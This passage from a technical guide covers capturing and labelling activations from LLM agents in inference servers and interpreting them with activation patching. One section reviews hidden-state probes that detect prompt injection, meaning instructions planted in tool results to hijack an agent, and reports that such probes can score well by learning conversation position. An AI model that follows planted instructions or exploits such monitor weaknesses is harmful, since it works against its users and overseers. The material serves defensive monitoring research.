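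DMI-Lib also records its capture operations, but most of its design concerns handling the data afterwards. A GPU can produce activations faster than the connection to the CPU can carry them, and a hook that waits for each transfer stalls the model. Yu and colleagues therefore use a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory that the program fills in a circle, reusing each part once it has been emptied. Each hook quickly copies its tensor into a ring in GPU memory and writes a short note of the location and size. A separate CPU thread polls these notes and fetches the data in groups while the model keeps running. A queue holds the request identifiers and token ranges, which the server knows before the pass begins, and DMI-Lib joins them to the data after the transfer.

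The buffer absorbs bursts, but a long overload still fills it. When Yu and colleagues tested this with prefill only and 325 hooks, including full attention patterns, the overhead was 575 to 726 per cent even with DMI-Lib. Users can choose between two policies for when the buffer is full. The default completeness policy slows the model down until the data has been moved out. The best-effort policy stops capturing some requests, which reduced the overhead from 692 to 56 per cent in one test.

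The best-effort policy is risky for agents because each turn is normally a new request, and one of the built-in strategies drops the newest requests first, so an episode can lose turns during busy periods. Which turns are missing would then depend on server load, which may itself depend on the length of the agents' contexts. The other built-in strategy prioritizes requests that match a pattern, and a researcher could use it to keep chosen episodes whole.

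DMI supports only the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families so far. On several GPUs, it captures whatever each rank holds and labels it with the rank, so users who want complete queries or keys have to join the parts themselves.

### Capturing only during prefill

Many studies do not need activations while the agent is running, so researchers can save the text and run the model over it afterwards in a single prefill. This computes the same activations apart from rounding. Goodfire recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking this way, and did not use CUDA graphs because they mainly speed up decode.

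Goodfire built activation capture into a modified copy of SGLang. The code takes the residual stream right after the layer adds the MLP output. By then the eight GPUs have combined their partial results, so the code doesn't have to assemble each vector from pieces. It copies each tensor to a reserved area of GPU memory, and a second thread transfers it to the CPU. A third thread separates the mixed batches into sequences, rejoins chunks of the same prompt, and labels every vector with its sequence and position before writing it to disk. Goodfire later built steering on the same code and used it to change the model's reasoning during generation.

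vLLM now has a capture feature of its own, starting with version 0.18.0. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that it reuses machinery for speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large model checks them. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had a way to deliver them. The capture feature sets up a dummy draft model that stores the hidden states in its own key–value cache, and a connector then writes them to disk. vLLM manages this memory like any other cache, which means that chunked prefill and batching work without extra bookkeeping.

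vLLM saves activations for prompt tokens only. To get activations for an agent's own responses, the researcher has to send the finished transcript back as a prompt and request one new token. Users choose the layers by number. According to vLLM's documentation, the last layer's output is saved without the final normalisation, whereas the last entry in Hugging Face's list of hidden states for Llama models includes it.

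Prefill run after an episode can only be used to read activations. Experiments that test how changing activations affects an agent's behavior must make the change during the episode, which EasySteer is built to do. When vLLM loads the model, EasySteer finds the layers by class name and wraps each one in code that can edit its output. Users can restrict the edit to certain positions, certain tokens, or one of the two phases, prefill and decode. EasySteer can also apply several vectors together, with a rule for handling two that affect the same position.

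### What capture and steering cost in speed

Each tool's own developers ran the tests in this table, except that DMI-Lib's developers tested vLLM's built-in capture.

| Tool | Test | Cost compared with no capture or steering |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | OPT-30B, 1,000 completions, one layer, all tokens | About 20% slower than plain vLLM |
| DMI-Lib, offline | Three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters in Hugging Face, one H100, seven hooks per layer | 0.4–6.8% overhead |
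| DMI-Lib, online | The same models in vLLM, hidden states from all layers, up to 16 requests per second | Under 10% more time per output token |
| EasySteer | 1.5-billion-parameter model, one A6000, steering at all 28 layers, batched requests | 6.5% lower throughput for long outputs, 12.3% for short ones |
| vLLM's built-in capture | Qwen3-4B, one A100, prefill at batch size 32, no storage | 41.7% lower throughput |

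The tools can't be ranked from these rows because the models, the data captured and the baselines all differ. DMI-Lib's offline figure is relative to Hugging Face, which is already slower than an inference server. The test used 500 requests from two collections of chat conversations, and in it plain PyTorch hooks had an overhead of 34 to 60 per cent and nnsight 54 to 71 per cent.

vLLM-Lens has the largest overhead of the tools that capture during generation, but it was still 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers in its developers' benchmark. It was 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. The developers had tuned the plugin on the cluster where they ran the comparison, which may have favoured it. Some of the 20 per cent may come from running without CUDA graphs, since the plugin uses ordinary PyTorch hooks.

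vLLM-Lens was 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of nnsight 0.6.3, but that comparison is already out of date. In a provisional test of a newer development version of nnsight, the two tools were equally fast on one GPU, and nnsight was 1.9 times slower on four. A researcher who already uses nnsight should test its current release before switching.

EasySteer's reported speedup of up to 22.3 times over other steering tools comes mostly from vLLM's batching. That figure compares it with repeng, a steering library based on Transformers, on long outputs with many requests at once. With one request at a time, EasySteer is only about 1.6 times faster, at 57 tokens per second against 35. Steering also slows single requests more than batched ones. Applying three vectors at all layers reduced the speed of single requests on short outputs from 68 to 44 tokens per second, or 34 per cent, compared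 with 19 per cent for batched requests. All these tests used vectors of zeros to keep the output the same length, so they measure the time added by the steering code but not the time added if steering makes an agent take more steps.

The available figures for vLLM Hook are for the older version 0, and they seem to conflict. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, used it with Granite 3.1 8B to detect prompt injection, which is text planted in an input to take over the model. Detection added about 1 per cent to the runtime, compared with 9 per cent when a second model call did the same job. But Yu and colleagues found that vLLM Hook raised the time to the first token from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds, even at one request per second. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Ko and Chen needed information from selected attention heads, while Yu and colleagues exported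 the hidden states of every layer, pausing the model for each transfer.

Version 1 should do better, because it no longer blocks CUDA graphs. Ko and colleagues call its decoding overhead small but give no measurement. Version 1 also needs vLLM's newer execution code, which vLLM's *Model Runner V2* describes as a complete rewrite. Plugins tied this closely to a server's internals tend to depend on its version, so it makes sense to keep the same plugin and server versions throughout a study.

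The weak result for vLLM's built-in capture comes from ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*. DMI-Lib lost 2.7 per cent in the same test while capturing about 13 times as much data per token. The gap was much smaller at a batch size of one, where DMI-Lib lost 14 per cent and the built-in feature lost 20 per cent.

### How much storage activations need

The size of an uncompressed capture is a simple product:

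$$\text{bytes} = T \times L \times C \times d \times b$$

Storing the captured activations takes $TLCdb$ bytes, where $T$ is the number of tokens, $L$ the number of layers, $C$ the number of hook points per layer, $d$ the hidden size and $b$ the number of bytes per value. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) considers 1,500 tokens in a model with 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192. At two bytes per value, capturing one hook point per layer takes about 2 gigabytes, and capturing three takes 5.9 gigabytes.

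Goodfire's harvest shows what this means for a large dataset. Goodfire captured one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens, in order to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features that people can interpret more easily. The compressed files took about 33 terabytes, or 11,000 bytes per token. Goodfire doesn't state the model's hidden size. If it is 7,168, the uncompressed size would be:

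$$3 \times 10^9 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 \approx 43\ \text{terabytes}$$

Compression would then have saved about 23 per cent. Each additional layer would add roughly 33 terabytes, so ten layers would need about 330 terabytes.

The harvest ran at 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs, so it would take about 60 hours on one machine or six hours on ten. At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of a naive speed, the same job would take almost a year.

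For agents, episode length matters as much as the number of layers. The next table assumes an episode of 100 turns and 100,000 tokens, and takes its model dimensions from Desai and colleagues.

| What the researcher keeps | Size for one episode |
|---|---|
| All tokens, 80 layers, three hook points per layer | 393 GB |
| All tokens, 80 layers, one hook point per layer | 131 GB |
| All tokens, one layer | 1.6 GB |
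| Last prompt token of each turn, 80 layers | 131 MB |
| Last prompt token of each turn, one layer | 1.6 MB |
| Token identifiers only, at four bytes each | 0.4 MB |

These sizes assume the researcher stores each token's activations once. A hook that saves the whole prompt on every model call stores the activations for earlier tokens again each time. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the 100 prompts contain 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or 5.05 million in total, and one layer takes 83 gigabytes instead of 1.6. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total. Prefix caching removes most of the repeats, but the hook then receives no vectors for the cached tokens.

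### What to discard

The easiest way to capture less data is to drop hook points that add no information. A researcher who keeps the residual stream before and after each attention and MLP block can recover that block's output by subtraction, with some rounding error.

Capturing fewer layers saves more. A small pilot of perhaps 50 episodes, with all layers captured, usually shows which few are worth keeping for the full run. Keeping several neighbouring layers is safer than keeping only the best one, because the best layer in a small sample may not be the best in the full data.

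The largest saving comes from keeping fewer tokens. The last prompt token of each turn is often enough to study what led the agent to choose an action. One of the examples for vLLM Hook v1 uses the hidden state at that token to estimate, before the agent acts, whether the next action will follow an instruction planted in a tool result. IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the documentation of the plugin's code, reports that capturing only the last token takes the same time however long the prompt is. However, a single position can miss information that the model holds at earlier tokens and only uses later, for example halfway through writing a tool call.

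Tool results are good candidates to drop, since they are often long and the model didn't write them. In the running example, they make up 1,100 of the 2,000 tokens. A study of prompt injection needs to keep them, however, because they contain the planted text. Storing an average over each tool result is a possible compromise, although it can hide one harmful sentence in a long document.

If a probe already exists, the server can apply it during the run and save only one score per token. At two bytes per score, the 100,000-token episode takes 200 kilobytes. The researcher can't try a different probe later without capturing the activations again.

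Researchers should always keep the token IDs, because anyone with the same model can recompute the activations from them. At Goodfire's speed, 100,000 tokens take about seven seconds on an eight-GPU machine, so recomputing may be cheaper than storing terabytes for a year. Saving only the text is less reliable, since a tokeniser can split the same text differently the second time. For a steered episode, researchers also need to save the steering vectors, layers, positions and scale, because otherwise the second run produces the activations of an unsteered model processing a steered model's text.

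## Matching captured activations to turns, roles and tokens

A captured activation needs a label that ties it to one token in the episode. For a single prompt, a layer and a position are enough. But an agent's model processes the conversation again at every call, and the surrounding software may rewrite parts of it between calls, so position 650 can be one token in the second call and a different token in the third.

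### A label for every vector

The label should give the episode, turn, role, token position and layer. It should also give the token's ID and the number of the model call that computed the vector, so that readers can detect when the history was rewritten.

The table below labels the running example and adds some invented details: a 480-token system prompt, and responses that begin with 60, 50 and 70 tokens of reasoning. The generation prompt has four tokens, as in Llama 3.

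| Positions | Turn | Role | Content | Call that first computes the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–480 | 1 | System | Instructions | 1, prefill |
| 481–596 | 1 | User | Request | 1, prefill |
| 597–600 | 1 | Template | Generation prompt | 1, prefill |
| 601–660 | 1 | Assistant | Reasoning | 1, decode |
| 661–699 | 1 | Assistant | Tool call | 1, decode |
| 700 | 1 | Assistant | End marker | 2, prefill |
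| 701–1,096 | 2 | Tool | Result | 2, prefill |
| 1,097–1,100 | 2 | Template | Generation prompt | 2, prefill |
| 1,101–1,150 | 2 | Assistant | Reasoning | 2, decode |
| 1,151–1,179 | 2 | Assistant | Tool call | 2, decode |
| 1,180 | 2 | Assistant | End marker | 3, prefill |
| 1,181–1,876 | 3 | Tool | Result | 3, prefill |
| 1,877–1,880 | 3 | Template | Generation prompt | 3, prefill |
| 1,881–1,950 | 3 | Assistant | Reasoning | 3, decode |
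| 1,951–1,999 | 3 | Assistant | Answer | 3, decode |
| 2,000 | 3 | Assistant | End marker | None |

Each row applies to all 32 layers, so it is simplest to store the layer as an axis of the array and keep one label per token.

Token 700 belongs to turn 1 but first gets activations in call 2, so code that uses the call number as the turn number mislabels it as turn 2.

Without prefix caching, the three calls produce 3,877 vectors per layer (3,580 in prefill and 297 in decode) for only 1,999 positions. The earliest vector for each position is the one to keep. The repeats are useful as a check, because they should match the earlier vectors up to rounding if the history has not changed.

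Role labels should come from the list of messages, because the markers in the token sequence can indicate the wrong role. The template for Alibaba's open Qwen3 models puts tool results inside a block with the user's role marker, so a script that relies on the markers would label those results as user text. The renderers library from Prime Intellect, a company that trains agents, records which message each token came from. Another approach is to find the text span and map it to tokens. *REVEAL* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find comparable positions in different models, such as the last input token before a response and the response's first and last content tokens. It leaves template markers out of the response endpoints and skips any turn in which a position is missing.

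Each position is labeled with its input token, but the logits there are for the next token. The logits for token 661, the first token of the first tool call, therefore come from the vector at position 660.

### What the Qwen3 template removes

Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning between two thinking markers before they answer. When the chat template turns the messages into tokens, it keeps the reasoning in responses after the most recent user message and deletes it from earlier responses.

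The running example has only one user message, so all the reasoning stays in place during the episode. If the user then asks a follow-up question, the template deletes 180 tokens of reasoning, and the history shrinks from 2,000 tokens to 1,820. The first deletion is at position 601, so only the first 600 tokens keep their old activations. The other 1,220 are still in the prompt, but their positions and activations change because the text before them is different.

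The template can also delete reasoning in the middle of an episode. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents to use a command line, describes a harness that sends every observation in a user message. The template deletes the reasoning that precedes the latest user message, so each observation can trigger another deletion. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, describes the same problem. With such a harness, the second prompt of the running example has 1,040 tokens instead of 1,100, and the third has 1,770 instead of 1,880. Qwen3's template makes an exception for user messages that consist of a tool result wrapped in the template's result tags, so whether the reasoning is deleted depends on how the harness formats tool results.

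### Tool calls and text that come back as different tokens

A tool call usually passes through a parser before it is fed back to the model. In an example from Hugging Face's *Agentic RL*, the model generates a calculator call as a sequence of tokens, and the parser turns it into a function name, `calculator`, and an argument, `2+2`. At the next model call, the chat template converts this object back into text, which may have different spacing, a different order of arguments, or `False` where the model generated `false`.

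Control markers can change too. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a model that sometimes writes a marker in the wrong place. If the marker appears in the decoded text, the server encodes it as ordinary text the next time, so the model no longer receives the single control token it wrote.

The same text can correspond to different tokens, because a tokeniser splits a string in one standard way but a model can generate it in other pieces. According to Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, "HAVING" can be H + AVING in one sequence and HAV + ING in another. Both versions have two tokens, so a check that only compares token counts misses the change.

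*How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, compared the tokens of completions with the standard encoding of the same text. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on school maths problems, 4.1 per cent of 2,048 completions differed without the chat template and 5.2 per cent with it, and few tokens differed even where many completions did. Rewriting was more disruptive in a set of constructed cases, where reapplying a chat template changed the text in 4 of 6 and writing a parsed tool call back changed it in all 9. These cases are too few and too deliberately chosen to give a rate for real traffic, but they suggest checking tool calls before the tokeniser.

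Summarising the history has a larger effect than any of this. After Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter list of items, most of the old vectors have no counterpart in the new prompt, so the label table should treat that prompt as a new sequence within the same episode.

The token IDs of every call reveal all these changes. vLLM returns them for both the prompt and the response if the request sets `return_token_ids` to true, as vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains. A few lines of code then find the point where the history changed:

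```python
def common_prefix(a, b):
    n = 0
    for x, y in zip(a, b):
        if x != y:
            break
        n += 1
    return n

old = call["prompt_ids"] + call["response_ids"]
kept = common_prefix(old, next_call["prompt_ids"])
changed = kept < len(old)
```

If `changed` is true, the first `kept` tokens can keep their labels, and everything after them needs new ones.

*ProRL Agent* (2026), a system for training agents, prevents the changes by storing the token IDs with each message and reusing them in the next prompt, so it only tokenises new messages. This works well in an experiment built from scratch. For studying an agent that people already use, it is better to leave the harness alone and record where the history changed, because preventing the changes gives the model a different input from the one it normally gets.

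### Live capture and replay

Live capture records activations while the agent works. Replay runs the finished transcript through the model, feeding in the recorded tokens instead of sampling new ones (teacher forcing). Because attention is causal, the two methods should produce matching activations if the weights and tokens are the same and nobody changed an activation in either run.

The most common mistake is to replay a conversation from its messages instead of its token IDs. The chat template then formats the whole conversation at once and may delete reasoning that the model had in its context at the time. Putting the history into a custom format is also a mistake, because the format itself can affect the model. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compared three Qwen models' own multi-turn template with a version that put the same information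 into one user message. The models' own template scored about 6 to 8 per cent higher on multi-turn tool calling.

If the history changed during the episode, no single replay can reproduce all the activations. The researcher has to replay each call separately, using that call's prompt and response. In the running example, with a harness that triggers deletions, this means replaying three sequences of 700, 1,120 and 1,890 tokens, or 3,710 in total, instead of one sequence of 2,000.

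A hook that steers the agent only during decode has no effect in a replay, because the replay processes the whole transcript as prefill. To reproduce the first response, the researcher has to convert the decode phase into token positions and steer tokens 601 to 699.

Rounding differences remain even when everything else matches. A GPU may use different routines for one token than for 2,000, or for a different mix of requests in the batch, and these can add numbers in a different order. Yao, Liu and colleagues ran the same weights in vLLM and in FSDP, PyTorch's system for training a model across several GPUs. They found extreme cases in which one system gave a token a probability of 1 and the other gave it a probability of 0, though they were comparing output probabilities rather than hidden activations. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports bit-for-bit agreement between vLLM and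 a training library for Qwen3-1.7B, using operations whose results do not depend on the batch.

Most studies do not need live and replayed activations to match exactly, but researchers do need to know how much they differ. A practical test is to capture a few dozen episodes live, replay them, and compare the vectors position by position. Small differences scattered over the episode are probably due to rounding. A jump that starts at one token and persists suggests that a token changed or that a hook was active in only one of the runs. If the vectors are for a probe, comparing the probe's scores is most useful.

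Replay can also use a different model from the one that wrote the transcript. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) converted other models' transcripts into Qwen3-8B's tokens and applied a probe trained on Qwen3-8B. This probe detected planted instructions about as well as each model's own probe. The method is useful for monitoring a closed model, but because the activations come from Qwen3-8B, they show that the planted text is detectable and provide little evidence of what the original model was doing.

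### Which position to read

The second turn of the running example offers four natural places to read:

| Read position | Tokens | What the model has done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 1,100 | Processed the tool result, written nothing |
| Last reasoning token | 1,150 | Written its reasoning, but not the call |
| First token of the tool call | 1,151 | Started a call, but not written its arguments |
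| Mean over the response | 1,101–1,179 | Written the whole response |

The last prompt token is a good choice when the model acts straight away. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in the verb of the request. Qwen3-8B began its response to one prompt in each pair with a tool call and to the other with ordinary text. Patching showed that the difference was available at the final prompt position, as one would expect when the next token begins either a tool call or ordinary text.

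If the model reasons first, the decision may not exist yet at that point. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested this with tasks in which one fact determines whether the agent is authorised to take an action. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Their probe predicted a later violation with an AUROC of 0.580 at the last prompt token after the agent had read the fact, and 0.941 at the end of the reasoning, just before the call.

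Part of that gap exists because the early reading has to predict an action that may be several turns away. A classifier trained on the text did about as well as the late reading, and a language model that read the agent's reasoning did slightly better, but the early probe beat both by a little.

Dong and colleagues trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained a planted instruction. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the signal was strongest near the marker that opens the assistant's response. It could persist through the reasoning but weakened after the model wrote a tool call.

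Activations at the first token of a tool call are poorly suited to detecting the choice to make a call. That token already starts the call, so a probe can score perfectly by recognising the token. These activations are better suited to comparing calls, for example to predict which arguments will follow.

A mean is less sensitive to the choice of token, but it can hide a short signal. If something appears at only one of the 79 positions in the second response, averaging divides it by 79. A mean over the full response also comes too late to influence the text, although a harness can still use it to block the tool call. As a compromise, *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) applies its probe to the mean over the reasoning written so far. Averaging reasoning and tool calls separately is usually better, because a combined mean depends on how much of the response is reasoning.

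The last prompt token also varies with the settings. In Qwen3 it is normally the line break after the word "assistant". With reasoning switched off, the template adds an empty pair of thinking markers, so the last token is the blank line after them. A probe trained in one mode needs to be tested again in the other.

### The tool-call risk probe in vLLM Hook

The tool-call risk probe in IBM's vLLM Hook reads one layer's hidden state at the last prompt token. It returns the probability that the agent's next action will follow a planted instruction, and a verdict of pass or flag. In the running example, the probe would read positions 1,100 and 1,880. Position 600 comes before any tool result, so a high score there would be a false alarm.

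Ko and colleagues give no accuracy figures for this probe and cite no study behind it, although they do for most of their other examples. No evaluation appears to have been published elsewhere, so the best available evidence comes from similar probes at the same position.

Dong and colleagues got the most favourable results, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, office, Slack and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. Their probes reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models, on attacks, task types and system prompts that were all absent from the training data. They chose the layer that scored best on the same test data, so these figures are probably a little high.

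However, these probes detect whether the agent has read a planted instruction, while vLLM Hook's probe is supposed to predict whether the agent will follow it, which seems much harder. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested both tasks on three small models. Detecting a planted instruction gave an AUROC of 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Predicting compliance gave at most 0.72 on InjecAgent, another benchmark of this kind, and 0.54 on AgentDojo.

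High detection scores may be misleading. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, repeated Dong and colleagues' method on six models. They also trained a classifier without activations, using only seven numbers that described the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, and it still scored 0.91 to 0.98. In AgentDojo, planted instructions arrive at predictable moments and make tool results longer, so a probe can score well by learning when they tend to appear.

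Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with its clean twin, the same moment in a run without the planted text. In applications they had been trained on, the probes flagged a median of 80 per cent of the clean twins at the default threshold. They also flagged 98 per cent of harmless notices formatted like an attack. With the type of classifier held constant, adding such cases to the training data cut false alarms from 59 to 17 per cent on clean twins and from 95 to 11 per cent on the harmless notices. But it also weakened detection in new applications, where the classifier caught only 58 per cent of attacks written as plain text, down from 89 per cent.

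Results are also weak for a related task, predicting whether a tool call will be wrong. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on ordinary AgentDojo runs and tested them on both ordinary and attacked runs. AUROCs ranged from 0.431 to 0.731 across three models and four conditions. The model's average uncertainty over the tokens of the call predicted errors better in all twelve cases, though few of the differences were statistically significant. That measure has an advantage because it is computed from the call itself, while the probe's vector is captured before the model writes the call. The probes also used only the last layer, which may not be the best one.

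Anyone who wants to use vLLM Hook's probe should therefore test it on their own agent, with labels that record whether the next call carried out the planted instruction. Turns from the same task share most of their text, so they should all go into either the training set or the test set, as in Bhandari and Lingthep's study. The label table can also be used to train a classifier on only turn numbers, positions and segment lengths, the comparison Kale and Vishwanath used. If this classifier scores almost as well as the probe, the probe may have learned little more than position in the episode.

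## Activation patching to find which layers and positions matter

A probe can find information in an activation that the model never uses. Activation patching tests whether the model uses an activation by copying it from one run into another and measuring how much the output changes. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a version they called causal tracing to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Wang and colleagues used patching to work out how GPT-2 small arrives at the correct answer, "Mary", when it completes a sentence in which John and Mary go to the office and John gives a book to someone. Zhang and Nanda re-examined both cases in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* and found that some of the conclusions depended on details of the method.

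### Three runs and one copied activation

The procedure needs two prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers. For example, Zhang and Nanda use "The Eiffel Tower is in" (Paris) and "The Colosseum is in" (Rome).

1. In the clean run, the model processes the first prompt, and a hook saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the second prompt, and the researcher records the logits.
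3. In the patched run, the model processes the second prompt again, but a hook overwrites one activation with the saved one from the clean run.

The usual score, $m$, is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer, here Paris minus Rome. Dividing by the gap between the first two runs gives the normalised recovery:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

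If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, then

$$R = \frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75$$

so one copied activation restores three quarters of the gap. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean score. Values outside this range are possible. A negative value means the patch pushed the model further towards Rome.

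The ratio becomes unstable when the gap is small. With scores of 0.3 and 0.1, a rounding error of 0.1 looks like 50% recovery. Pairs whose gap falls below a threshold set in advance should therefore be dropped before averaging.

### Sufficient or necessary

Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the activations they replace are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), who use these terms in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two methods are not symmetric.

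For the reverse direction, the natural measure is the share of the gap that the patch destroys:

$$D = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the activation that restored 0.75 lowers the clean score only from 4 to 3 when the researcher patches in the other direction. Then $D$ is 1/6, or about 0.17. The two results are compatible, because the clean run may contain a second copy of the same information.

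Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with two parts, A and B, that feed a third part, C:

| How C works | Copy clean A into the corrupted run | Copy corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Breaks the behaviour |
| C needs either A or B | Restores the behaviour | No effect, because B is still clean |

A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence on its own. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, says that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was somewhere else. This is wrong whenever C needs both parts. Specialists also confuse the two directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, associates copying corrupted values into a clean run with sufficiency and "OR" cases, but the table shows that such a patch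 has no effect in OR cases.

### Reading a layer-by-position sweep

A sweep repeats the patched run for every layer and position. Take the second turn of the running example and suppose that the first tool result contains an order status at position 850, "shipped" in the clean transcript and "pending" in the corrupted one, each a single token. With reasoning switched off, the model responds to one status with a tool call and to the other with an answer. The score is the logit of the tool-call marker minus the logit of the answer's first word, read at position 1,100. A sweep of the residual stream might give these invented recoveries:

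| Residual stream | Position 849 | Position 850, the status | Position 1,096, end of the result | Position 1,100, last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 8 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0 |
| After layer 16 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| After layer 24 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| After layer 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The experimental setup determines much of this table in advance. Position 849 precedes the change, so its activations are the same in both runs and patching them has no effect. Copying the clean embedding at position 850 turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, which makes the recovery exactly 1. After the last layer, only position 1,100 feeds the logits being scored. A sweep that produces different values in these cases usually has a bug, often a wrong layer number or a shifted position.

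The middle rows show that information about the status stays at the status token through the early layers. By layer 24, most of the information that matters has moved to the last prompt token, some of it passing through the end of the tool result.

A high value at layer 24 can come from earlier layers, because the patched vector contains everything the first 24 layers added at that position. To find the parts that moved the information, a researcher patches the outputs of individual attention heads and MLPs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and then moving to these smaller parts.

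Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, ran requests for two different tools and swapped the output of one head or MLP at a time, averaging over ten pairs of tools. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, attention accounted for 80 to 88 per cent of the summed effect. That total can mislead because each model has far more heads than MLPs. The average MLP had 1.94 times the effect of the average head in Gemma and 4.19 times in Qwen. Under 5 per cent of heads carried a disproportionate share of the attention effect. The score was for one tool alone, so it would also fall if a patch damaged tool calling in general.

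### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. If patching head A changes the output, A may act through a later head B, or it may act directly while B only amplifies or dampens the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching can't distinguish between the two.

Path patching separates them by changing what one part receives from another. Wang and colleagues and, separately, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed it. Because the residual stream is a sum, the edit for a direct path is simple. If $x_B$ is the residual stream that B reads in the corrupted run, and $s$ is A's output, then B alone receives

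$$x_B' = x_B - s_{\text{corrupted}} + s_{\text{clean}}$$

Every other part still receives the original stream. B's new output then continues through the model as usual. If this restores the clean answer, A works at least partly through B. Patching the path from A straight to the logits tests A's direct effect on the output.

Path patching is difficult because there are so many possible paths. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, which makes 507,904 pairs with the sender in an earlier layer than the receiver. Researchers therefore use path patching only on a few heads already picked out by an ordinary sweep, but the sweep can miss some. Wang and colleagues had identified three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of them when they patched single heads after changing the second "John". They concluded that finding the full circuit takes both path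 patching and extensive manual inspection.

### Attribution patching

For the 1,100-token prompt, a sweep of the residual stream in Llama 3 8B takes 35,200 patched runs, one for each layer and position. A sweep of every head at every position takes over 1.1 million. Attribution patching replaces all of them with an estimate based on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes when each number in an activation changes slightly:

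$$m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}} \approx \left(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}\right)\cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Attribution patching takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass on the corrupted prompt, no matter how many parts of the model the researcher wants to test. The backward pass requires keeping intermediate values in memory, and these take up a lot of space when the context is long. Inference servers don't normally compute gradients, so the researcher has to run the model in ordinary PyTorch.

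Because the estimate approximates a curved function with a straight line, it can miss parts that matter. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified two classes of failure that produce many such false negatives. One can occur when the attention softmax is saturated. Suppose a head compares two tokens with scores of 10 and 0, so that 99.995 per cent of its attention weight goes to the first. A patch lowers the first score to −5, and the weight falls to 0.7 per cent. The gradient before the patch is about 0.000045, so the linear estimate of the drop is 0.0007, while the true drop is 0.993. The estimate can also miss a head that raises the output score directly and lowers it through a later layer, because the two gradients may cancel even though a full patch changes one route more than the other.

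Kramár and colleagues still found attribution patching better than the other fast methods they tested. Their version adds a correction for each class of failure and performs even better. They also give a way to bound the probability that the estimates have missed something.

How well the approximation works on agents is less clear. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, compared it with real patches on transcripts of a code-search agent. The rank correlation (1 means an identical order) was 0.56 to 0.61 in three Qwen3 models and about 0.43 in two Gemma 4 models. At 0.6, the estimates are good enough to make a generous shortlist but too rough to report as results, so the shortlisted places still need real patches.

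### From a patching result to a mechanism

The corrupted run can use unnatural inputs. Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding strong random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as the name of a landmark, and located factual recall in the early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on 145 pairs of prompts, replacing the subject with another real one instead of adding noise. The peak in the patching effect near layer 16 of GPT-2 XL was no longer prominent. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

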